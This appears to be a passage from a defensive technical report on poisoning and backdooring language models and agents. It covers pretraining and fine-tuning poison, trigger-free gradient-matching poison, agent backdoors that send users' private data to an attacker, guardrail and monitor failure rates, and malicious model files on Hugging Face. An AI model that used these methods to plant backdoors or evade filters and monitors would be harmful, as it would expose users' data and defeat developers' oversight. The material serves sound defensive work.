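Poison that gets into the dataset may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models kept less of the bias than small ones. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for their command-running backdoor, which survived better in larger models, so developers can't rely on post-training to remove the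 effects of poison that a weak filter misses.

Evidence of propaganda in commercial training data is also thin. The Pravda network, about 150 Russian sites, has published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had changed a model through training, and thinks chatbots that cite them mostly find them through web search.

### Removing duplicates

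Developers remove duplicate documents mainly because repetition wastes computing power and encourages models to memorise text. Removing duplicates also stops an attacker from filling the training data with thousands of copies of one poisoned page. The NSA recommends methods that also catch copies with small changes in wording or format.

Removing duplicates is a weak defence against an attacker with a language model. Hu and colleagues generated their more effective poison from 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which gives 500,000 combinations. In the comment experiment, a tool that removed duplicate documents did not affect how much of the poison survived, because each comment was on a different page. Comparing individual paragraphs would catch identical comments, but not paraphrased ones.

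Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a fixed trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore looks useful against triggers made of odd strings, but it may do much less against ordinary prose that presents a dangerous command as normal.

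### How good a filter has to be

Suppose that *N* poisoned documents reach a filter that removes a share *r* of them. The number left is

$$
N_{\text{left}} = N(1-r)
$$

To leave fewer than 250, *r* must be greater than 1 − 250/*N*.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Left if it removes 90% | Left if it removes 99% | Removal rate needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 25 | Over 90% |
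| 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 | Over 99% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Over 99.95% |

If an attacker writes ten times as many pages, the developer must cut the filter's miss rate to a tenth to keep the number that get through the same. Writing more pages takes little effort, but the last few percentage points of detection are usually the hardest to gain.

The number 250 comes from one experimental setting, a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, measured before post-training. Other attacks may need more or less, so 250 is not a safety limit.

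Published results suggest that removal rates above 99% would be hard to achieve. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images that found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 test datasets, while three rival filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. A 90% rate falls just short of what the table requires for 2,500 documents, and a filter for captioned images can check whether the picture fits the words, which isn't possible with plain text. On text, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that most of the filters it tested on a mathematics dataset found none of the 100 poisoned examples.

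Running several filters in a row helps if they miss different things. Two filters that each remove 90% of poisoned documents would together remove 99% only if the second also catches 90% of what the first missed. Poison written as ordinary technical prose is likely to get past both for the same reason.

Stricter filtering also discards more clean text. Losing 1% of it may be acceptable, since nobody has to review the discarded documents and the filters in the comment experiment already rejected about 93% of pages with genuine comments. But some kinds of text would be discarded more than others. A filter that looks for instructions to download and run scripts would discard many legitimate installation guides, which a coding agent needs to learn from.

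A high removal rate can also mislead if the filter rejects clean pages almost as often as poisoned ones. Developers usually train on a planned amount of text, so they replace discarded pages with others from the web, some of which are also poisoned.

### Poison that never contains the trigger

A developer that suspects a particular trigger can search the dataset for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that this search can find nothing even when the data has poisoned the model. They taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training text.

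Their method relies on gradients. When a model trains on a text, the gradient determines the direction in which its weights move. The researchers took an existing model and calculated the gradient for the secret prompt and response, *s*. They then searched for a different text, *p*, whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction:

$$
\max_{p}\ \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(s),\ \nabla_\theta L(p)\big)
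$$

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and *θ* is the model's weights. The cosine is 1 when a small training step on *p* moves the weights in the same direction as a step on *s*.

They added such texts to the training data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. In the largest model, less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to leave a trace that had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance. The test checked whether the secret response was among the model's most likely predictions, so the result is very strong evidence that the model had learned the association, but weaker evidence that it would produce a long payload. The researchers wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data.

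For now, ordinary filtering stops this attack. The poisoned texts were mostly jumbled words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one of them low quality, though Bouaziz and colleagues expect that others could make the texts less conspicuous. The attacker also has to train a similar model first, and the experiments assumed that both models split text into tokens the same way.

### Sampling for review

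Reading a random sample will almost never find rare poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer has to read about 3/*p* documents, where *p* is the poisoned share. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, that is 12 million documents.

Sampling by source works far better. If those 250 documents all came from one website with 1,000 pages in the dataset, a reviewer who read a dozen pages from that site would very probably find one of them. Reviewers should take a few documents from each of many sources, starting with recently registered domains, sites that suddenly grew, and pages whose comments changed between two crawls. Graf and colleagues recommend checking for changed comments automatically. This kind of review would still miss poisoned comments scattered over thousands of sites.

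Reviewers should also read a sample of what the filters rejected. This shows how much good text the developer is losing, and can expose an attack that the filters mostly stopped but that may still have some pages in the dataset.

### Tracing a later finding

If someone finds a backdoor a year after release, the developer needs to know which documents caused it, where they came from and which other models trained on them. That requires keeping the exact text used in each training run, along with its provenance records and filter scores. With these, an investigator who finds one bad page can pull up everything else from the same site or campaign.

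Banerjee proposes that the developer feed the entire frozen dataset back through the finished model and watch for dangerous behaviour. If the training text contains the trigger, it should set off the backdoor at some point, which would expose both. This only works if the dataset is tamper-proof, since an attacker inside the company could otherwise delete the poison after training.

Having the model read the dataset takes roughly a third of the computing power of the original training run, and writing responses takes more. The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, though Banerjee argues that only a few kinds of behaviour are harmful enough to matter. The check would have to use the finished assistant or agent in its normal conversation format, because the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' models hardly showed before post-training. It would probably miss a backdoor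 like the one in *Winter Soldier*, whose trigger does not appear in the data.

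## Vetting fine-tuning data and agent traces

A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, so a developer can check them all, which is impossible with pretraining text. But a small dataset is easier to poison. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a supplier of fine-tuning data can add 100 far more easily than a stranger can get 100 web pages past a crawler and several filters. Fine-tuning also comes late, so less training follows to weaken what the model learned from the poison.

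If 100 of 4,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 120 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Recognising it is harder, because a poisoned example can look like ordinary work. A dataset this small makes slow checks practical, such as having a language model read or rewrite every example.

### Who supplies the data

Instruction examples pair a request with a good answer. Staff, contractors and volunteers write some, and developers download others from public repositories. Many now come from a "teacher", an existing model whose answers a new model learns to imitate. The AI company Writer took tasks from its own specialists and outside collections for the agent model in the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), and used only machine-generated examples for post-training.

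A teacher model therefore needs vetting like any other supplier. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) warns that people who download a teacher, or rent one online, can hardly tell whether it has a hidden behaviour that their own model will inherit.

An attacker can also poison instruction examples without a trigger phrase. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, covers poison that affects a single task. A few planted examples teach the model to insert chosen content, such as a country's name, into its answers whenever it does that task. The model behaves normally on other tasks.

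Preference ratings record which of two answers a rater liked better. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, or to adjust the assistant directly through direct preference optimization (DPO). A dishonest rater can reverse some of the choices without adding any text, so a text filter can't detect the change. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites two groups who put a backdoor into the reward model, and the assistant then learned the backdoor from it.

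The number of ratings an attacker needs is less clear. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of new pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. Extra clean data would then give more protection than it did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who can choose which existing ratings to reverse may need only a small subset. The paper proposes a version of DPO that tolerates a limited number of reversals. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier defences gave limited protection.

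Honest raters also disagree and make mistakes, so one odd rating is weak evidence of poisoning. A developer can have several people rate the same pairs of responses and look for a rater who differs from the others mainly on one subject.

Agent traces come from people who record themselves doing a task, from data vendors and public datasets, or from a developer's teacher agent using websites and software tools. In the last case, anyone who controls a page or tool that the agent uses can influence the training data.

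### How few poisoned traces it takes

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to get a backdoor into an agent. The attacker could supply poisoned traces, publish a backdoored base model, or tamper with the websites and tools that a teacher agent uses. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's private information or instructions to the attacker's server. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, used a set of customer-service tasks that require software tools and a set of tasks on websites.

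To test the effect of poisoned traces, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 clean customer-service traces and a varying number of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

The leak rate jumps so steeply between 80 and 100 poisoned traces that the jump could easily come at a different number for another model, so a developer should not treat 40 as safe. With 200 poisoned traces, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47% of tests, while models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99%.

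On the web tasks, each training sample was a single step, pairing a page with the agent's next action. The attack began to succeed with 225 poisoned samples added to about 45,000 clean ones. With 454, it succeeded 99.1% of the time.

When 5% of the web samples were poisoned, a passage of ordinary prose worked as a trigger 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Filters that look for strange strings therefore target the less effective kind of trigger.

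The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean traces, and far more than the same models before fine-tuning. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* (Boisvert, Puri and Drouin) points out that a developer might choose a compromised model because it seems better.

For the second route, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned already backdoored models on clean data. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the customer-service agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tests. The web agents leaked data in all of theirs, even though their clean examples came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned. Both backdoors were unusually strong because a quarter to a half of the earlier training data was poisoned. A backdoor planted with 100 traces might fade sooner, but developers can't count on their own clean data to remove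 it.

For the third route, the researchers hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. Some teacher agents followed these instructions, and their traces recorded the theft as part of the task. Other models checked whether each web trace made sense and kept only those with high scores, but the final dataset of 54,000 samples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones. The customer-service dataset had 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000.

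Fine-tuning on these traces raised the rate at which models obeyed the same hidden instructions from 41% to 91.7% in web tests and from 17% to 100% in customer-service tests. The attacker did not need access to the dataset. However, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack mostly made the agents more vulnerable to a prompt injection that already worked some of the time. The web agent completed only 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning, so part of the rise in web tests may come from learning to use a browser.

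All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but many developers now add reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect that rewarding an agent for finished tasks would not remove the backdoor, because the poisoned agents finish their tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What the guardrails caught

Guardrail models inspect text or actions and flag what they classify as harmful. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on the training data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples the guardrail caught, then the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

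| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned directly | Tools, poisoned directly | Web, hostile pages | Tools, hostile tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

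Most of these filters were useless here. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service traces because they contained addresses and card numbers, which such work requires. The one good result, AprielGuard's 69.3%, came on data that still contained the attacker's written instructions.

Even that filter would have left too many poisoned samples. Catching 69.3% of 1,242 leaves about 381 (Boisvert and colleagues give 372), and the web attack began to work at 225. The filter would have had to catch 82% to leave fewer than 225. The comparison is rough because the 225 comes from the experiment with directly poisoned data, which had a different trigger.

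On the customer-service data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would have left 158 of the 200 poisoned traces in the dataset and removed half of the clean ones, raising the poisoned share from 5% to almost 8%.

Developers can do more than delete the flagged samples. AprielGuard raised about 860 correct alarms on the web data and no false ones. A developer who had recorded which pages each trace visited could have looked up the pages behind those alarms and dropped every trace collected there, probably including most of the poisoned traces the guardrail missed.

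Deleting only the suspicious steps from a trace may not make it safe for fine-tuning. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 machine-written traces, some of which showed an agent taking harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When the harmful actions were removed from the traces before fine-tuning, the rate still rose to 24.6%. Traces that were harmless from the start produced a rate of 15.5%, so part of the increase came from the fine-tuning itself or from the model that wrote the traces.

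Dixit studied one model with a single test prompt and no deliberate attacker, but the result is a good reason to discard an entire suspect trace. Some developers already do this for other purposes. *TrajLong* (2026) describes removing leaked test questions from training data by dropping the entire trace and every example made from it.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried to catch the backdoor in the trained agents with Watch the Weights, a detector that works out how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags tasks that use those changes in an unusual way. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and 100% of the clean web tasks. The researchers blame these false alarms on the data they used to teach the detector what was normal, which differed from the agents' actual work.

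Language models that judged each action as the agent worked gave mixed results. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught 100% of the malicious actions, GPT-5 nano 89% and the full GPT-5 only 29%, all without false alarms. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% but also flagged 59% of harmless actions. GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89%, and the full GPT-5 caught 23% and wrongly flagged 34%. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, so judging an action requires understanding what the user asked for. These tests don't show how well the same models would screen training data, where they could read the whole trace before deciding.

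None of the defences in the study counted how often the agent sends data to each address in the traces. An unfamiliar address that appears 100 times in 4,000 traces would stand out. The count takes minutes, although an attacker could evade it by sending the data through a service that the agent normally uses, such as email.

### Filtering for quality and outliers

Developers already filter traces for quality. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Writer first applies fixed rules on length, repetition and failed tool calls. A model then checks whether the agent completed the task, and two more models decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the trace. Writer also records each dataset's task source and teacher models. The filters remove traces in which the agent repeats itself or strays from the task, but a trace in which the agent completes the task and also leaks data could pass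 unless one of the models detects the leak.

Outlier filters look for examples that would change the model in an unusual way. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute each example's gradient, the weight change it calls for, in the model's output layer. They then break it down into its 16 strongest directions and measure how evenly the change is spread over them:

$$
\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}
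$$

Here *k* is 16 and *σ_j* is the strength of direction *j*. The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly. The researchers say poisoned examples score higher because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it to connect the trigger with the payload, which spreads the change more widely. The filter plots all the scores, looks for a gap between a low group and a high group, and removes the high group.

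They tested the filter on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10% poison and four kinds of trigger. Without a defence, attack success ranged from 50% to 99.5%. The filter caught every poisoned example and cut attack success to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. It also caught every poisoned example when they varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%.

The filter took only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model. It wrongly removed less than 1% of the examples from three clean datasets and 10.6% from a fourth. A developer with a varied dataset could therefore lose some of its most unusual examples, which may be the ones the developer needs most.

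These results are excellent, but the test was narrow. Every poisoned answer contained the same planted line with a malicious link, which clean answers lacked. Zhao and colleagues also tried and failed to evade their own filter, but they kept that line in the poisoned answers. They did not test agent traces or preference ratings. Developers should therefore test a filter on their own kind of data before relying on it.

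Some poison does not show in any single example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden preference write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that hinted at the preference. Models trained on the rest still picked up the preference. None of 11 defences reliably prevented this, including a judge given an exact description of the attack and a model that paraphrased every answer. Two of these defences, a word-count filter and a language-model filter, caught 100% of an ordinary backdoor dataset.

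In most of these tests the entire dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. So the attack mainly threatens someone who gets a whole dataset from one supplier or uses an untrusted teacher model. Questioning the finished model helped somewhat. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in 100% of the tests on poisoned models and 30% of those on clean ones. This worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

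### Rewriting examples before training

A developer can have a language model rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones are poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) guides the rewriting with harmless reference examples. For each training example, software searches a trusted collection for the most similar texts and gives them to the rewriting model, together with the original and a general instruction to make it safe. The developer then trains on the rewritten version. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, a harmless result is more likely with the references than without them, but the proof doesn't establish how likely it is.

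They tested the method on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, against five backdoor attacks that each made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with reference examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% |
| CleanGen, which filters the model's output as it writes | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |

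The remaining 30.7% is a serious risk, and for the largest model the rate was 44.6%. The method also reduced the harm from poison without a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, and then made harmful requests. The models complied with 57% to 76% of the requests without rewriting and 26% to 35% with it. The two Llama models had complied with less than 3% before the attack, so rewriting restored only part of their safety training.

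In a timed run, rewriting increased the total time for preparing data, training and testing by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean instruction dataset to check whether rewriting made the data less useful. They gave models trained on it seven standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, and average scores stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4%.

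Those tests don't show whether rewritten examples still teach the details that a company fine-tunes a model for, such as product codes, legal wording or the exact format of a tool call. A rewriting model could easily damage an agent trace by changing one argument. It may also leave poison that doesn't look harmful, such as a favourable mention of a brand. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, paraphrasing usually weakened the planted preference but did not remove it.

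### Auditing the result task by task

Some poison can be detected only after training, by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find poison that affects one task and has no trigger phrase. The audit needs only the outputs of both models, including the probabilities of the most likely next words.

The audit starts with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a short continuation of every prompt, and then the base and fine-tuned models each predict every word of it. The auditor ranks the tasks by how much the two models' predictions differ and keeps the top three. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a high rank alone doesn't prove poisoning.

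For each of the three tasks, the auditor then collects 90 answers from each model and looks for words in the fine-tuned model's answers that appear in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers. If such a word, or a phrase containing one, appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor reports the task and the word or phrase.

Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 216 poisoned models with 7 to 8 billion weights, 108 based on Llama and 108 on Qwen. Each had been trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the models it missed were ones where the attack had largely failed. It identified 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another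 48.

The audit doesn't change the model, so its only drawback for usefulness is the time spent on false alarms. Generating the fine-tuned model's answers took about 2.3 minutes per task on a high-end processor. Testing all 141 tasks instead of three would take about 31 times as long, and it wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

The audit's main weakness is its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also struggled when the clean data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, identifying the right task for at most 2 of 12 models, although keeping the top ten tasks raised this to 8. An attacker can also rotate between several names for the same thing, so no single phrase appears often enough. A developer that knows what is in its dataset can at least make sure its own tasks are on the list.

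A scanner that reconstructs triggers would not fill this gap. Sun and colleagues ran one on 18 of these models, and it flagged none because the models had no triggers.

### An order of checks

No published test covers all of these defences on the same data, and Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another. A developer therefore needs several checks. Checks on suppliers come first because clever wording can't defeat them. Rewriting comes after filtering because it would destroy the odd phrases and repetitions that filters look for. Investigators look for them too, so the developer should keep the originals.

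| Step | What to do | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the source | Record who or what produced each example or rating, and every page and tool behind each trace | Nobody can say where a suspicious example came from |
| 2. Compare suppliers | Look for phrases, opinions or actions that are common in one supplier's data and rare elsewhere | A later check finds poison that all comes from one supplier |
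| 3. List the actions in traces | Count the addresses, commands and permission changes, and ask whether the task needed them | The trained agent contacts an address that nobody approved |
| 4. Run filters | Use at least two that work differently, and drop a flagged trace whole | They flag clean and poisoned examples at similar rates, or flag mostly ordinary personal data |
| 5. Read by hand | Read everything flagged, plus a random sample from every supplier | Two reviewers disagree on most of the flagged examples |
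| 6. Rewrite, if the wording is not essential | Rewrite instruction answers, but leave tool calls alone | Names, numbers or formats change, or a suspicious phrase survives |
| 7. Audit the trained model | Compare it with the base model on every task in the dataset | Users report a recurring phrase or action that the audit missed |

A filter may flag nothing because the data is clean or because it missed the poisoned examples. To test the filter, a developer can add harmless test examples to a copy of the dataset, such as traces in which an agent makes an unnecessary call to one of the developer's own servers, and count how many the filter catches. If it misses most of them, a clean result on the real data is little evidence that the data is safe.

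## Accepting a model made by someone else

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the data it learned from, so it can't run the checks described so far. It can find out who published the files, whether they match what that publisher released, and whether loading them would run hidden code. The intake procedure has six steps: confirm the publisher, pin the exact version, check hashes and signatures, scan the files, load the model in isolation, and record the result.

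### How loading a model can run code

AI developers who use Python often save models with pickle, its built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that some instructions fetch a Python function by name and others call it with values from the file. Harmless models need these instructions to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands, starting malware while the model is still loading.

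Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent this. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so it contains no code for the loading software to run. GGUF, a format designed for running language models efficiently, also stores only data.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered the model in no other format. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). New projects may be using pickle less, but the older files are still available.

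Large language models are less exposed because their developers mostly release them in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The model runs without that file, so a company can leave it out of the download. If a repository offers the same weights in both formats, the company should take only the safetensors version.

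A model with safe weights can still come with unsafe files. Some models need their own Python code, which can do anything other Python code can. A configuration file can point the loading software to other files, including pickle files. Options such as "trust_remote_code" in Hugging Face's Transformers library let a repository's code run, so a company should leave them off unless someone has read that code.

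The chat template needs reading too. This short file turns a conversation into the layout the model learned in training, for instance by marking which words come from the user. An attacker who edits it could add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

Other model formats have also had security problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes vulnerabilities in the loading software of Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that don't depend on ordinary pickle loading. Avoiding pickle removes the most common risk, but the loading software still needs security updates.

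### Confirming the publisher and pinning the version

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI model at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page copied the text of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. Unlike the original, it told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

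The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same malicious script. They had been online since 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery. Five had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is a safe format, but the malware was in the script beside the model.

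Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. It is safer to follow the link to the repository from the developer's own website. Someone who did that for Privacy Filter would have reached OpenAI's account rather than one called Open-OSS. Anyone who ran the script should assume the attacker controls the computer, wipe it, and use another machine to change every password that was stored on it.

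Once the company has found the right repository, it should pin the version by recording the identifier of one exact revision. Otherwise, its software may download the latest version, including any change an attacker made after the company's review. Pinning doesn't control what a script downloads from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change the attack without changing the repository. The company should therefore also keep its own copy of the approved files and block the model from fetching others.

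### Hashes, signatures and the Miasma worm

A hash protects the buyer only if it comes from somewhere an attacker can't change. An attacker who takes over a repository can replace both the model and the hash listed next to it. A digital signature helps because it ties the hash to a key or identity that the attacker may not control.

*Sentry* (2025) describes how model signing works in Sigstore, a widely used signing system. The software computes a hash of the model file, signs it, and stores the signature with the material needed to verify it, such as a certificate. A public log lets others check the signature too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models, which works with Sigstore as well as with ordinary keys and certificates. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA uses the specification to sign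 all the models it publishes in its catalogue.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers on open repositories commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates, configuration or surrounding code, which people expect to edit. Signing everything together and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent the template attack in that study, but developers who share models openly rarely do this.

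The original developer's signature also doesn't cover compressed copies. Many people download a version that someone else has quantised, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantising changes the file's hash, so the signature no longer matches. A company can avoid relying on a stranger by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself.

Signatures also give no protection if nobody checks them. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 popular tools for installing software packages and found that only two verified everything they downloaded. These tools install ordinary software rather than models, but the software that loads models depends on the packages they install.

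Software with a valid signature can also contain malware. One example from June 2026 is Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that stole login credentials. *Miasma* (2026), by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that attackers inserted the worm into at least 32 packages that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Together, those packages had about 80,000 downloads a week.

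The attackers first took over an account on the code-hosting site GitHub through a malicious add-on for a code editor, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). They used the account to add a release program to short-lived side branches of the code, which avoided the review required for the main branch. That program obtained a genuine publishing credential and released the infected packages with valid provenance records. Red Hat found no infected packages in its products and closed the incident on 17 June. The worm also reached Microsoft, where it planted malware aimed at AI coding agents, according to Constantin's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026).

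The provenance records followed SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that such a record names the source repository, the exact revision and the automated process that built the package. Miasma's records were valid because the attackers really had used Red Hat's repositories and GitHub's build system. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that "every supply-chain trust control in the path passed".

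A stricter check that accepted only packages built from the main branch might have caught Miasma, which used a side branch. The same check would have failed a few weeks earlier, when attackers used a related worm to infect 42 packages from the software project TanStack. SLSA (2026) says the records for those packages correctly named the expected repository, process and main branch, because the attackers' code was running inside the normal release process. The worm later infected more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

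Some reports said the TanStack packages met SLSA's Level 3, which requires a build system that isolates each build from the others and from the signing credentials. SLSA corrected those reports. npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, and a Level 3 build system would have blocked that attack. But even Level 3 doesn't guarantee that the source code is harmless.

A signature on a model can show that the file came from the developer's account or release system and hasn't changed since, but an intruder may have used that account. An honest developer could also sign a model that had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

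### Scanning the files

File scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and list the functions the file would call. The free scanner ModelScan checks these against a list of forbidden functions, Fickling checks them against a list of approved ones, and PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Scanners that rely on a forbidden list can miss a dangerous function that nobody has added to it, while those that rely on an approved list flag many harmless models that use unusual functions.

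*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested all three on 85 known malicious models and 3,000 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues ran them on 685 harmless pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. The table combines the results of both tests.

| Scanner | Malicious models caught, of 85 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 | Share of the 685 harmless files it could scan | Share of scanned files flagged |
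|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | 85 | 2,834 | 99.6% | 99.4% |

All three are good at finding known malware. They find other collections harder, and ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues tested it on. PickleScan's false alarms also vary widely between the two tests in the table, perhaps because the files differed or because the researchers counted its milder warnings differently.

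Fickling flags so many harmless files that a company can't use it to accept or reject models automatically. It is more useful for inspection. Kellas and colleagues used it to list the functions in models from more than 1,400 repositories, and a reviewer could do the same for a single suspicious file.

ModelScan has the opposite problem. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (*Beyond F1*, 2026) tested version 0.8.6 at eBay in August 2026 on 135 kinds of artificial file, 70 of them malicious. It reached a verdict on only 67 kinds, all correctly, and reached none on 48 of the malicious kinds. A company that accepts any file that doesn't trigger an alarm would have let all 48 through.

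Two other scanners, Fickling 0.1.12 and ModelAudit 0.2.52, caught all 48, but ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless kinds, and Fickling flagged all 50 that it judged. Most of the harmless files deliberately used unusual loading instructions, so a company would probably see fewer false alarms from ModelAudit on ordinary models. A company should treat a missing verdict as a failed scan, and then try another scanner or ask the publisher for a safetensors file.

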